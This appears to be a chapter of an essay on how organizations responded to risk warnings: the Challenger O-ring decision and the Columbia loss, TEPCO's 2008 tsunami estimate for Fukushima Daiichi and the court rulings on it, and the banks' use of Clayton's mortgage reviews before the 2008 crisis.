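On the afternoon of January 27, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening from participants' testimony.

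Thiokol's engineers sent NASA charts of earlier seal damage, small-scale tests and booster test firings, and discussed them on a conference call. Their argument was mainly mechanical. When a booster ignites, the pressure opens a gap in the joint, and the rubber has to fill it within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. After the flight at 53°F, he had found jet-black grease between the rings, which showed that hot gas had passed the first ring. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

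Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Another participant pointed out that blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F, so cold did not seem to be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the damage at 53°F had been much worse. He had no more data, though he had been trying to get measurements of the rubber's resilience since October. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

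Although NASA had favored engineering judgment over statistics in the dispute over failure rates, its managers were now unpersuaded by engineers who had no statistics to support their judgment.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive there, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason recalled that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut an eighth of an inch out of them, a point in favor of launching that had not come across earlier. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it was safe to launch. The NASA officials above Marshall who made the final decision never heard about the engineers'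 objections. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Lund later said that he had changed his mind because he could not prove that the seals would fail. Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He noticed this reversal only days later. Mason, however, remembered a calm discussion in which NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

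Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the data were not conclusive but showed things "going in the wrong direction". Inconclusive data would normally have meant a delay, because Thiokol had to show that the seals were safe. If Thiokol instead had to prove that the seals would fail, that change could have decided the outcome, because the same data would then have meant a launch. But a risk can be far too large to accept even without proof that a seal will fail.

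### The flights nobody compared

The argument about temperature concerned flights on which the seals had suffered damage. The Rogers Commission later printed two plots of the flights by temperature, one showing only those with damage and the other showing all of them. In the first plot the damage seems scattered between 53°F and 75°F. The second adds the undamaged flights, none of which had launched with joints below 65°F. For the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, the record was:

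| Joint temperature | Damage | No damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it uses a 65°F cutoff chosen after looking at the data. But the data available on the night of the call were enough to answer the objection about the flight at 75°F, since damage could happen in warm weather but had happened on every flight below 65°F.

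In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley analyzed the 23 flights with logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature at launch, and at least 2% at 60°F.

These figures are uncertain. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger's launch, so the estimate extends the curve well beyond the data. No joint had failed completely before Challenger, so estimating the chance of disaster from the chance of damage required further assumptions. The statisticians also knew which variable to examine because they knew how the flight had ended.

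The decision didn't require a precise estimate of the risk. If waiting for a day at 60°F cut the risk from 13% to 2%, waiting was worth up to 11% of the value of the shuttle and seven lives. Even if the true reduction was only a quarter as large, waiting was worth almost 3% of that value, surely far more than NASA would have lost by delaying the launch until warmer weather.

The historical failure rate of 1 in 50 applied equally to every flight, so it was a reason to redesign the boosters or stop flying, but not to postpone this launch in particular. Engineers who knew how the rubber behaved warned about the cold, and a table of past flights would have helped them make their case.

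### A gamble or a mistake

According to Jones, the Rogers Commission held that managers under pressure to launch on time had bypassed safety procedures and knowingly accepted a launch they had been warned about. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a similar theory, that organizations break rules when competition pushes them to. She gave it up after finding in the records that much of what had looked like rule-breaking followed NASA's rules. For example, Marshall's booster manager had waived a launch restriction, imposed because of the O-rings, for six flights in a row. At NASA a waiver was a formal decision based on a risk assessment, though to outsiders it sounded like ignoring the restriction. Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from mistakes, not misconduct.

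Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. The first time a seal eroded, engineers studied the damage and judged the risk acceptable, which set a precedent for the next time. Eventually people compared each flight's damage with the damage they had already accepted, rather than with the original design, which allowed none. "It was conformity, not deviance, that caused the disaster," Vaughan wrote. People accepted the damage through official reviews, and the division of work between offices kept any one group from seeing how serious the problem was.

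The testimony partly supports this account. Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, said test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions. After the accident, some of the main decision makers still defended accepting the O-ring risk. Feynman also wrote that officials had "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion. But sincere belief in the seals does not explain how management arrived at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the whole vehicle. Feynman thought managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but he left open whether they did so for themselves or for the public. Jones writes that Vaughan did not consider whether the rules themselves were inadequate.

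The two explanations suggest different remedies. A manager who knowingly gambles already believes there is a danger, so hearing the failure rate again may change little. A manager who has slowly come to see damage as normal might benefit from an outside figure, because the failure rate of 2,900 earlier rockets does not change when a shuttle returns safely with a scorched seal. NASA's managers had such a figure but believed it did not apply to the shuttle's boosters.

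Jones traces the disaster further back, to the decision to stop risk analysis during Apollo. Without it, he argues, designers accepted a shuttle that put the crew beside the rockets and gave them no means of escape. His argument is plausible but hard to test, because realistic risk estimates might have led to a safer design or led Congress to cancel the program.

### The heat tiles and Columbia

After Challenger, NASA gradually returned to calculating probabilities. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe strong resistance from people who thought the analyses cost too much or relied on subjective judgment. A study for the launch of the Galileo spacecraft, which carried plutonium, gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for a shuttle failure. The first attempt at a comprehensive analysis, in 1995, put the risk of losing a shuttle between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. By then the official estimates were close to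 the 1 in 100 working engineers had given before the accident.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck had meanwhile studied the black tiles that protected the shuttle's underside from the heat of re-entry. They estimated in 1990 that the tiles accounted for about 10% of the total risk of losing a shuttle, and that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that share. On average, a tile in this group carried about 32 times as much risk as a tile outside it. NASA could not have learned this from its accident record, because it had lost only two tiles in flight, neither with serious results. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck ranked the tiles by risk so that inspectors could see where to concentrate before each flight.

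The study also identified debris as a danger that inspecting tiles could not remove. One of the two lost tiles had come off after debris hit it, probably a piece of insulation from the shuttle's external fuel tank. Kennedy Space Center in Florida managed the tiles, and Marshall in Alabama managed the tank, so making the tiles safer partly depended on work at another center. In 2001 Paté-Cornell and Dillon used this example to argue that analysts had to examine the shuttle as a whole. NASA was then developing software to calculate the risk, but the version in use treated sequences of failures as independent even when those sequences shared a cause.

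In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the tank during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and hit the front edge of the left wing. The damage let in hot gas during re-entry on February 1, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. Thirteen years earlier, the tile study had identified that loose insulation could damage the heat shield, although the study ranked tiles and the foam broke a carbon panel on the wing. NASA had found it easier to use the part of the study that helped one center do its existing job.

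The board that investigated Columbia, drawing on Vaughan's work, concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern that led to Challenger. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to accept it. Engineers who worried about the strike on Columbia again lacked the evidence to prove it was dangerous. Jones thinks both inquiries gave too little weight to the underlying failure rate. If that rate was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had about a 59% chance of losing at least one shuttle in the 88 flights from the return to service through Columbia's last mission. NASA had accepted a per-flight estimate in that range by the mid-1990s and kept flying, with more than 4,600 items on its critical list that could cause another loss.

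## The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The dispute over Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant in northeastern Japan, was about whether a kind of earthquake known from other parts of the seabed could also happen offshore from the plant. On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 meters above sea level. The water flooded their buildings and cut off almost all their electricity, and three of the reactors melted down.

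Nearly three years earlier, an executive at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had learned of a calculation that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. TEPCO had prepared the plant for 5.7 meters. A 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment in a shareholder suit, published by the Courts of Japan, gives a detailed account of what TEPCO did with the figure.

### How analysts arrived at 15.7 meters

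In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a Japanese government body, published a long-term assessment of the deep-sea trench off the country's northeastern coast. The Headquarters counted three "tsunami earthquakes" along the trench in about 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Such earthquakes raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The Headquarters could not tell where the next one would strike, so it treated the trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo, as a single zone. It assumed that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere in the zone, at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one in the next 30 years was then:

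1 − e^(−30 × 3/400) ≈ 20%

The Headquarters estimated that any particular stretch of about 200 kilometers had a roughly 6% chance of a tsunami earthquake in 30 years, or about 1 in 500 each year. That included the stretch off Fukushima, although it had no recorded tsunami earthquakes.

The 2002 assessment gave no wave height for the plant. In January 2008, TEPCO's civil engineers asked a subsidiary to calculate one. The nuclear regulator had told power companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, and the engineers expected its reviewers to insist that the recheck take the assessment into account. The subsidiary's analysts took a model of the fault that had slipped off Sanriku in 1896 and moved it south along the trench to Fukushima. They then simulated the waves with the standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, using the conditions that brought the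 most water to the plant. In the simulation, the sea rose to 15.7 meters at the southern end of the site, enough to put 5.7 meters of water on the ground around reactors 1 to 4.

### The case against the estimate

The Headquarters had little reason to treat the trench as one zone except that the plates meet in a broadly similar way all along it. No geological survey supported the idea. Some seismologists suspected that tsunami earthquakes need loose sediment, which is conspicuous in the trench only off Sanriku. If they were right, a similar earthquake off Fukushima might not cause a large tsunami.

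The count of three earthquakes was also doubtful. Members of the committee that drafted the assessment disagreed about where the 1611 earthquake had struck, and one suggested it was off Hokkaido, outside the zone. The chairman described placing it off Sanriku as a second-best solution and worried that a lower count would weaken the warning. The High Court concluded that the committee had settled some disagreements partly to warn the public.

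Other officials were wary of the result. The Cabinet Office's disaster staff would have preferred not to publish it and had a caution about its limits added to the preface. In 2003 the Headquarters rated the assessment C for both location and probability on a scale from A to D. The national disaster council, Fukushima prefecture and neighboring Ibaraki all left a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima out of their planning.

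The 15.7-meter figure rested on further assumptions. One of TEPCO's engineers conceded that seismology gave no grounds for using the 1896 fault model off Fukushima, and the analysts also chose the worst conditions for the plant. NASA's Apollo analysts had gone wrong by combining cautious assumptions in a similar way. TEPCO also had a much more reassuring estimate from 2004, when the same subsidiary put the yearly chance of a 10-meter tsunami at reactor 4 at slightly under 1 in 100,000. For that estimate, the subsidiary gave equal weight to the 2002 assessment and to the view that tsunami earthquakes happen only where they have happened before.

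These objections made the estimate uncertain, but several matter less than they seem to. Dropping the 1611 earthquake from the count would have lowered the estimated chance of a tsunami earthquake somewhere in the zone within 30 years only from 20% to 14%. The lack of a recorded tsunami earthquake off Fukushima is also weak evidence. If the chance of one there is 1 in 500 each year, the chance of seeing none in 400 years is about 44%, so the gap in the record is only a little over twice as likely if the skeptics are right. And when analysts used a model of the 1677 earthquake, the calculated wave still reached 13.6 meters.

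The specialists were divided, but on average they leaned toward the assessment. In 2004 the civil engineering society's tsunami panel surveyed six seismologists, who gave an average weight of 60% to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere in the zone. Eight seismologists answered a more detailed survey in 2008:

| View of tsunami earthquakes | Average weight |
|---|---|
| They happen only where they have happened before | 33% |
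| They can happen anywhere, but the fault slips less in the south | 29% |
| They can happen anywhere, with equal slip in the south | 39% |

### How much precaution the estimate justified

The Tokyo District Court later put TEPCO's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. Multiplying that by the yearly chance of a flood gives a rough limit on what TEPCO should have been willing to pay each year to remove the risk:

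| Source of the probability | Yearly chance | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 assessment, if every tsunami earthquake off Fukushima flooded the plant | 1 in 500 | 27 billion yen |
| TEPCO's second probability study | just under 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 billion yen |
| TEPCO's first probability study, from 2004 | just under 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 billion yen |

The figure of 27 billion yen overestimates the risk, because some tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima would have raised smaller waves. TEPCO received the second study only in late March 2011, after the accident, and the High Court considered the methods behind both studies immature. The losses leave out harm that money can't repair.

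Even 27 billion yen a year is far less than the cost of a shutdown. TEPCO would also have had to close Fukushima Daini, a second plant nearby, because the same calculation showed water reaching its main buildings. Together the two plants met about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. Nuclear fuel cost TEPCO at most 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour, while fuel for its other plants cost between 6.9 and 11.2 yen. Replacing the two plants' output of about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year would have cost roughly 400 to 700 billion yen a year.

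A cheaper precaution would have been to seal the doors and vents of the buildings that housed the power equipment for reactors 1 to 4. The equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements, and those openings could not keep water out. Sealing them might have been worth billions of yen over the plant's remaining life, even if the risk was only 1 in 10,000 a year. At 1 in 100,000, only inexpensive work would have been worthwhile.

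### How more study took the place of a decision

On June 10, 2008, TEPCO's engineers presented the calculation to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. It astonished everyone who had not seen it before. Keeping the water out would require a wall about 10 meters high on ground 10 meters above sea level, or a wall of about 3 meters combined with an offshore breakwater. The engineers told Muto that the assessment lacked clear evidence but could not be ruled out scientifically. He postponed the decision and asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways of protecting equipment.

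In July Muto chose to have the civil engineering society examine the assessment before TEPCO committed to any defenses. Meanwhile, TEPCO would complete the regulator's review with the society's existing method, which assumed no tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

The engineers then wrote a planning paper for a meeting with other power companies. They allowed about three years for the society to revise its method. They also wrote that TEPCO had no seismological data to refute the assessment and would find it hard to reject completely even after the study. Waiting for the study could therefore have helped TEPCO decide how high to build a wall, but probably not whether to act on the assessment.

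The referral let TEPCO put off saying whether the estimate was wrong and whether the plant was safe enough to run for three more years without new defenses. The plant kept running, just as it would have if Muto had rejected the estimate. The plan had a target date for the society's new method but none for building anything. The engineers recommended taking whatever measures were possible in the meantime, but when the tsunami came, TEPCO had no defenses against water higher than the plant's ground level of 10 meters.

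Consulting outsiders made the plan look better supported than it was. TEPCO described the plan to other power companies and to academics, and none of them opposed it. Some of the academics doubted the assessment, though one warned that TEPCO would need positive evidence to ignore the assessment. The High Court later counted the lack of objections in the executives' favor. But the outsiders could agree that the question deserved study without agreeing that the plant was safe in the meantime.

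The society was also reviewing a challenge to its own work. When its tsunami panel wrote the standard method, 17 of the 29 members other than the chairman worked for power companies or related businesses, and three more worked for the electricity industry's research institute. The High Court found no evidence of bias and noted that the US nuclear regulator had ranked the method among the most advanced in the world. Still, a panel with no stake in the method would have given more independent advice.

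TEPCO had used research to put off the question once before. In August 2002, days after the assessment came out, the regulator asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami it implied for Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator settled for an inquiry into how the Headquarters had reached its view. TEPCO then proposed to include the assessment in the society's research on tsunami probabilities, and the regulator did not object. No one at TEPCO ordered the calculation for more than five years.

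The review gave people a reason not to discuss the figure. In February 2009 the head of the department that managed the nuclear plants told TEPCO's chairman and president that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 meters was possible, but that TEPCO first had to settle what to assume. Nobody asked who these people were or why they thought so. The official taking the minutes wrote "problem" and "can't release" beside the tsunami item on the agenda papers. On March 2, 2011, nine days before the flood, the society's panel was still at work and decided to keep gathering evidence about another ancient tsunami, from the year 869.

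A citizens' panel that reviewed the prosecutors' handling of the case concluded that the referral was a way to delay, according to *上申書* (Kawai, Yasuda and Kaido, 2014), a petition by lawyers for the people who filed the criminal complaint. The High Court disagreed. It found that checking a six-year-old assessment before relying on it was reasonable, and that there was no realistic prospect that defenses ordered in 2008 would have been complete by March 2011. Even the engineers who wanted to act had felt no urgency, because their main concern was passing the regulator's review. These points justify checking the estimate before building a seawall, but they are a weaker defense for not taking cheaper precautions in the meantime.

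### What the courts decided

In the only criminal trial of TEPCO's executives, lawyers appointed to act as prosecutors charged the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, Muto, and Muto's superior Ichiro Takekuro over the deaths of more than 40 hospital patients who had to evacuate. AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025) reports that the Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, finding that they could not have predicted the scale of the tsunami. The Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in 2023. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final in March 2025, after Katsumata had died.

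In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a commentary on the Supreme Court's decision, the law professor Masahide Maeda (2025) explains that the prosecuting lawyers argued TEPCO should have shut the plant until it had a seawall. They did not argue that it could have finished one in time. The courts therefore asked whether the estimate showed a realistic enough danger to require a shutdown. They decided that it did not, because the evidence was thin, the Headquarters had given its own assessment a low grade, and some agencies had not fully adopted the assessment.

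One Supreme Court justice, Kusano, agreed with the acquittals but suggested that a different charge might have been possible, for failing to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. Reporting it would have required little of TEPCO and would have let someone outside the company decide whether the plant could keep running. The regulator might not have acted, since it had not insisted on the calculation in 2002.

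The shareholders initially won their suit. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered Katsumata, Muto, Takekuro and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The court found that the 2002 assessment had "a considerable scientific reliability" because it came from the country's leading researchers. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, the court held that Muto's referral amounted to a failure to act and called the delay extremely irrational. It also found that TEPCO could have made the main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, soon enough to avoid the accident.

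In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed that decision. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the presiding judge said TEPCO should have respected the assessment but was not necessarily legally bound to act on it. The High Court reasoned that if the executives could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to have to prepare at once, they would also have had to shut down the plant, because a tsunami could strike during construction. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown even to people who cared most about the power supply. The court thought the assessment was not that strong and that the executives' lack of urgency was understandable.

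The two civil rulings differ mainly over which precaution the estimate had to justify. By the rough figures above, the estimate was too weak to justify a shutdown but may have been strong enough to justify watertight doors. The High Court held that engineers before 2011 would first have tried to keep water off the site, and would not have relied on doors alone against a flood 3 to 5 meters deep. The District Court had pointed out that parts of Fukushima Daiichi and some other plants already had watertight rooms. Whether doors would have been enough is a real engineering question, but if a warning must be strong enough to justify a shutdown before it can create any other duty, an uncertain warning will almost never create a duty.

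Newsday (2025) reported a broader objection from Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders. He said that since nobody can yet predict earthquakes and tsunamis, the ruling means no one can be liable for neglecting safety. The High Court had partly anticipated this objection. It said that courts should hold executives to a stricter standard now that the accident has happened, and that earthquake science is unlikely to make such forecasts much more precise.

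The shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on the case by early December 2026. Evacuees' separate suits have continued, and in September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). Such awards are poor evidence of the executives' judgment, because a Japanese nuclear operator must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault. The Osaka court cleared the government, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the accident might well have happened even if regulators had acted. That ruling gives reason to doubt that heeding the estimate would have saved the plant, since the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one the analysts had modeled, but it has no bearing on whether the executives were right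 to wait in 2008.

Judges who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, yet the executives won every ruling except the one in 2022. None of the courts found that the 2002 assessment was wrong or that TEPCO was free to ignore it. Japan's parliamentary commission, which was not deciding legal liability, judged the company more harshly. It concluded in 2012 that collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO had caused the accident, which it called a "manmade disaster", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*.

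### Tokai No. 2 and Onagawa

At the February 2009 meeting, Takekuro asked what other plants were doing. An engineer replied that Onagawa, to the north, already stood on high ground and that Tokai No. 2, to the south, was considering changes. Of the two, only Tokai No. 2 is a close example of a company heeding the warning that TEPCO set aside.

Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen a high site from the start, so the plant's elevation was not a response to the 2002 assessment. In 2008 the company was preparing to ask experts to support its view that it did not have to plan for every earthquake possible under the assessment. It also backed TEPCO's proposal for more study. A wide safety margin like Onagawa's protects a plant even when its owner doubts a later warning.

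Japan Atomic Power, which owned the Tokai No. 2 plant, made a similar calculation from the same assessment TEPCO had. When it moved the 1896 fault south, the calculated tsunami at the plant reached 12.24 meters, enough to flood the site. In August 2008 its executives approved work on defenses against such a tsunami. When TEPCO proposed waiting for the civil engineering society, someone at Japan Atomic Power asked whether it was all right to put things off like this. The company accepted TEPCO's plan for the regulator's review but started building the defenses anyway.

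Between December 2008 and September 2009, the company fitted its buildings with watertight doors, shutters and low barriers. It also finished an embankment just over 10 meters high, using mud left over from ground-strengthening work, which probably kept the cost down. The embankment was high enough for the tsunami from a repeat of the 1677 earthquake, the milder case that the company planned to show the regulator. The doors and shutters were meant to give some protection if a larger wave came over it, and adding them at the same time reduced the risk of having to redo the work later.

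The High Court gave this example little weight. It found that Japan Atomic Power had not acted out of a belief that a disaster was imminent, and that the doors were inadequate because nobody had worked out what conditions they had to withstand. Tokai No. 2 also had an easier problem, since its embankment was only about 2 meters too low for the worst case, while Fukushima Daiichi needed a 10-meter wall. The doors might have failed in a deep flood. Even so, Japan Atomic Power took precautions it could afford without believing that a disaster was imminent or waiting for the experts to agree. The work on its buildings took nine months, and TEPCO had more than two and a half years between Muto's decision and the flood.

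## Banks and the reviewers they hired to check mortgages

Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street banks bought home loans in bulk from lenders such as New Century and packaged them into securities to sell to investors. Before buying a pool of loans, a bank often paid an outside firm to check some of them. The largest of these firms, Clayton Holdings, reviewed about 911,000 loans from January 2006 to June 2007. It found that 28% fell short of the standards it was checking, and the banks accepted 39% of those anyway, according to *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

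NASA's managers and TEPCO's executives doubted numbers from outsiders. The banks ordered the mortgage reviewers' numbers themselves and used them, though mostly not as warnings.

### How the review worked

Vicki Beal, a senior vice president at Clayton, described the process to the Commission in *Testimony of Vicki Beal* (2010). The bank chose which loans Clayton would check, generally 10% to 20% of the pool. It usually didn't tell Clayton whether it had picked them at random or because they looked risky. Reviewers compared each loan file with the lender's own guidelines, any stricter rules the bank had added, and the law. A loan that met the guidelines was graded Event 1. A loan that broke a guideline but had a strength to make up for it, such as the borrower's large savings, was graded Event 2. A loan that broke a guideline and didn't have enough strengths to make up for it was graded Event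 3.

The lender also saw the list of problems and could supply missing documents or argue for a better grade. The bank and the lender then agreed, generally without Clayton's involvement, on which loans the bank would buy and at what price. The bank could accept an Event 3 loan by waiving the problem.

Clayton's failure rate showed how often loans broke the rules that the lender claimed to follow, but it could overstate or understate the risk of default. An Event 3 loan might have an appraisal that didn't support the price of the house, or it might just have a borrower with a credit score of 640 when the guideline required 650. An Event 1 loan might have met a very lax guideline. Clayton also assumed the documents in each file were genuine.

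### How many failing loans the banks accepted

If 28% of loans fail and banks waive 39% of the failures, they accept 0.28 × 0.39, or about 11%, of all the loans reviewed. That was roughly 100,000 loans. The Commission published the figures for nine institutions:

| Bank | Loans that failed | Failures waived | Waived loans as a share of all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 42% | 31% | 13% |
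| Credit Suisse | 32% | 33% | 11% |
| Deutsche Bank | 35% | 50% | 17% |
| Goldman Sachs | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| JPMorgan | 27% | 51% | 14% |
| Lehman Brothers | 26% | 37% | 10% |
| Merrill Lynch | 23% | 32% | 7% |
| UBS | 20% | 33% | 6% |
| Washington Mutual | 27% | 29% | 8% |
| All | 28% | 39% | 11% |

Deutsche Bank may have been among the more careful banks, although it seems the most reckless by the last column. Testifying with Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, Beal said that Deutsche Bank had unusually strict rules and had largely stopped Clayton from awarding Event 2 (hearing transcript in Mehta, 2010, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*). More loans therefore failed Clayton's review, and the bank's own staff decided which of them to accept. The credit-rating agency Moody's similarly told the Commission that a pool with many waivers under tight standards can be safer than a pool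 with none under loose standards.

This explanation fits JPMorgan less well. JPMorgan waived about the same share of the mortgages that failed review as Deutsche Bank did, but its failure rate was only average, so there is less evidence that strict rules caused extra failures. The comparison is uncertain because the banks bought from different lenders and Clayton took the figures from a trial version of its reports.

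### The loans nobody checked

Banks probably put far more failing loans into securities by checking only small samples than by waiving failures. If a bank has Clayton check 1,000 loans from a pool of 10,000, then at the average rates 280 fail, and the bank waives 110 and rejects 170. If the other 9,000 loans fail at the same rate, they include 2,520 failures that nobody has identified. The bank ends up with 9,830 loans, of which 2,630, or 26.8%, would fail a review. That share would have been 28% without any review, and still 25.9% if the bank had waived nothing.

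If the bank had picked the riskiest loans for its sample, the unchecked loans would have a lower failure rate than the sample. But even at half the sample's rate, they would include 1,260 failures, more than eleven times the number of waivers.

A random sample is useful mainly for judging the loans outside it. In Kahneman and Tversky's terms, the banks treated a 28% failure rate as singular information about the loans Clayton had checked, when it was distributional information about the whole pool. Johnson agreed at the hearing that a bank would remove failing loans from the sample and do nothing about the 90% of loans outside it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Goldman Sachs later acknowledged that it typically did not look for more bad loans even when the sample suggested that the rest of the pool probably contained them. At Citigroup, a trader who had read the reviewers' reports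 wrote in an email that "we should start praying" and that it would be no surprise if half the loans "went down". The department said the bank securitized the pools anyway.

Banks could have checked more loans. Johnson recalled samples covering 50% to 100% of loans in the 1980s, compared with 5% to 10% during the boom. The lenders had gained bargaining power and used it to limit the checks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Morgan Stanley Agrees to Pay $2.6 Billion Penalty* reports that the bank acknowledged it had not enlarged its samples partly because it didn't want to harm its relationship with its largest subprime lenders. The manager responsible for these reviews was told to "stop fighting" and recognize that the bank needed loans from its biggest suppliers every month.

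The lender Fremont also kept putting a loan into new pools until buyers had rejected it three times. If each buyer checked a random 10% of its pool, a loan rejected once had a 1% chance of being checked in both of the next two pools.

### A warning to investors and a discount to banks

Johnson thought banks had used Clayton mainly to help negotiate the price of loans. A buyer who planned to keep the loans could take the failure rate as a warning, while one who planned to sell them soon could use it to bargain.

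Suppose 28% of the loans in a $100 million pool fail review, 10% of passing loans and 20% of failing loans eventually default, and each default loses 40% of the loan. Expected losses are then $1.12 million higher than if every loan had passed. A bank that plans to keep the pool needs a discount of at least that much to make up for the added losses, but a bank that will sell the pool at full price gains from any discount. If the lender takes $500,000 off the price, the selling bank keeps that amount and the investors bear the extra $1.12 million.

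This works only if the investors don't know the failure rate. The documents banks gave investors typically warned that "a substantial number" of loans might be exceptions to the guidelines, with compensating factors. They did not disclose how many loans reviewers had checked, how many had failed or how many failures the bank had waived. Kurt Eggert, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, said that sellers had in effect told investors who asked for more information to take it or leave it. Some investors refused, he said, and the banks found others who had not yet seen the problem.

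Johnson rejected the idea that banks had gone looking for defective loans to buy cheaply. From about 2000 to 2005, he said, lenders often had more bargaining power than banks, because a bank that refused to pay full price would lose the whole pool to a competitor. By his account, banks accepted defective loans to keep their suppliers and began paying less for them later, as the problems became more common. Whether a bank bought the loans for the discount or to keep a supplier, it could believe Clayton's figure completely and still have no financial reason to stop buying.

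The banks responded differently when a finding could cost them money. Clayton also checked whether loans broke consumer-protection and other lending laws, and a bank that bought an illegal loan could be liable for it. Johnson said that clients gave these findings "100 percent attention" and that most refused to buy the loans, whereas they would negotiate over a breach of credit guidelines. Beal agreed. Both kinds of findings came from the same firm, reviewing the same kinds of loans for the same banks, so distrust of outsiders cannot explain the difference. Johnson attributed it to liability, though a legal violation may also be more clear-cut than a weak credit file.

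### Who paid Clayton and whom it told

Banks paid Clayton a standard fee for each loan it reviewed, whatever grade it gave. Clayton therefore earned nothing extra by passing a loan. But the bank still chose the reviewer, the sample and the rules, and it decided whether to hire the same reviewer again. The Big Picture's *Why the Banks Were Thrilled About $8.5B Settlement* (2013) quotes testimony in which a witness agreed that team leaders had passed on clients' wishes for reviewers to ignore certain defects. The witness's affidavit described Clayton supervisors. One person's testimony can't show how common this was, but a flat fee would not have prevented it. (A later section covers an experiment with auditors whose pay did not come from the companies they audited.)

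Eggert told the Commission that the profit motive discouraged reviewers from exposing bad lending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Link between mortgages and Wall Street securities rewarded risky loans, panel told* (2010). But neither Johnson nor Beal described a bank dropping Clayton for failing too many loans. The Commission found clearer cases of lenders penalizing their own reviewers. New Century's internal auditors rated its loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews, and the president of its lending subsidiary cut the auditors' budget. A separate quality assurance department had found severe errors in the company's loans. The chief operating officer recommended removing those results from the tools that tracked loan performance, and the company later closed the quality assurance department and dismissed its staff.

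Clayton's reports belonged to the bank that ordered them. Clayton did not send them to investors, and it generally did not know which loans a bank had bought or securitized. But it worked for most of the big banks, so it was unusually well placed to see that the problem was not confined to one of them. Johnson said that he first saw the overall figures in 2007, when the market was already failing. He was alarmed that Clayton had graded just 54% of loans Event 1. Clayton took the reports to its clients, who mostly welcomed them as a management tool, although a senior manager at Deutsche Bank worried that people might misunderstand them.

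Johnson also testified that Clayton had offered the three main rating agencies, which graded the safety of securities for investors, its system for tracking exceptions. Clayton met with Standard & Poor's and Fitch in 2006 and with Moody's in 2007. Johnson said all three liked the idea but none adopted it, because banks would have taken their business to an agency that didn't use the data. An agency that wanted stricter ratings could therefore lose customers without making the securities any safer.

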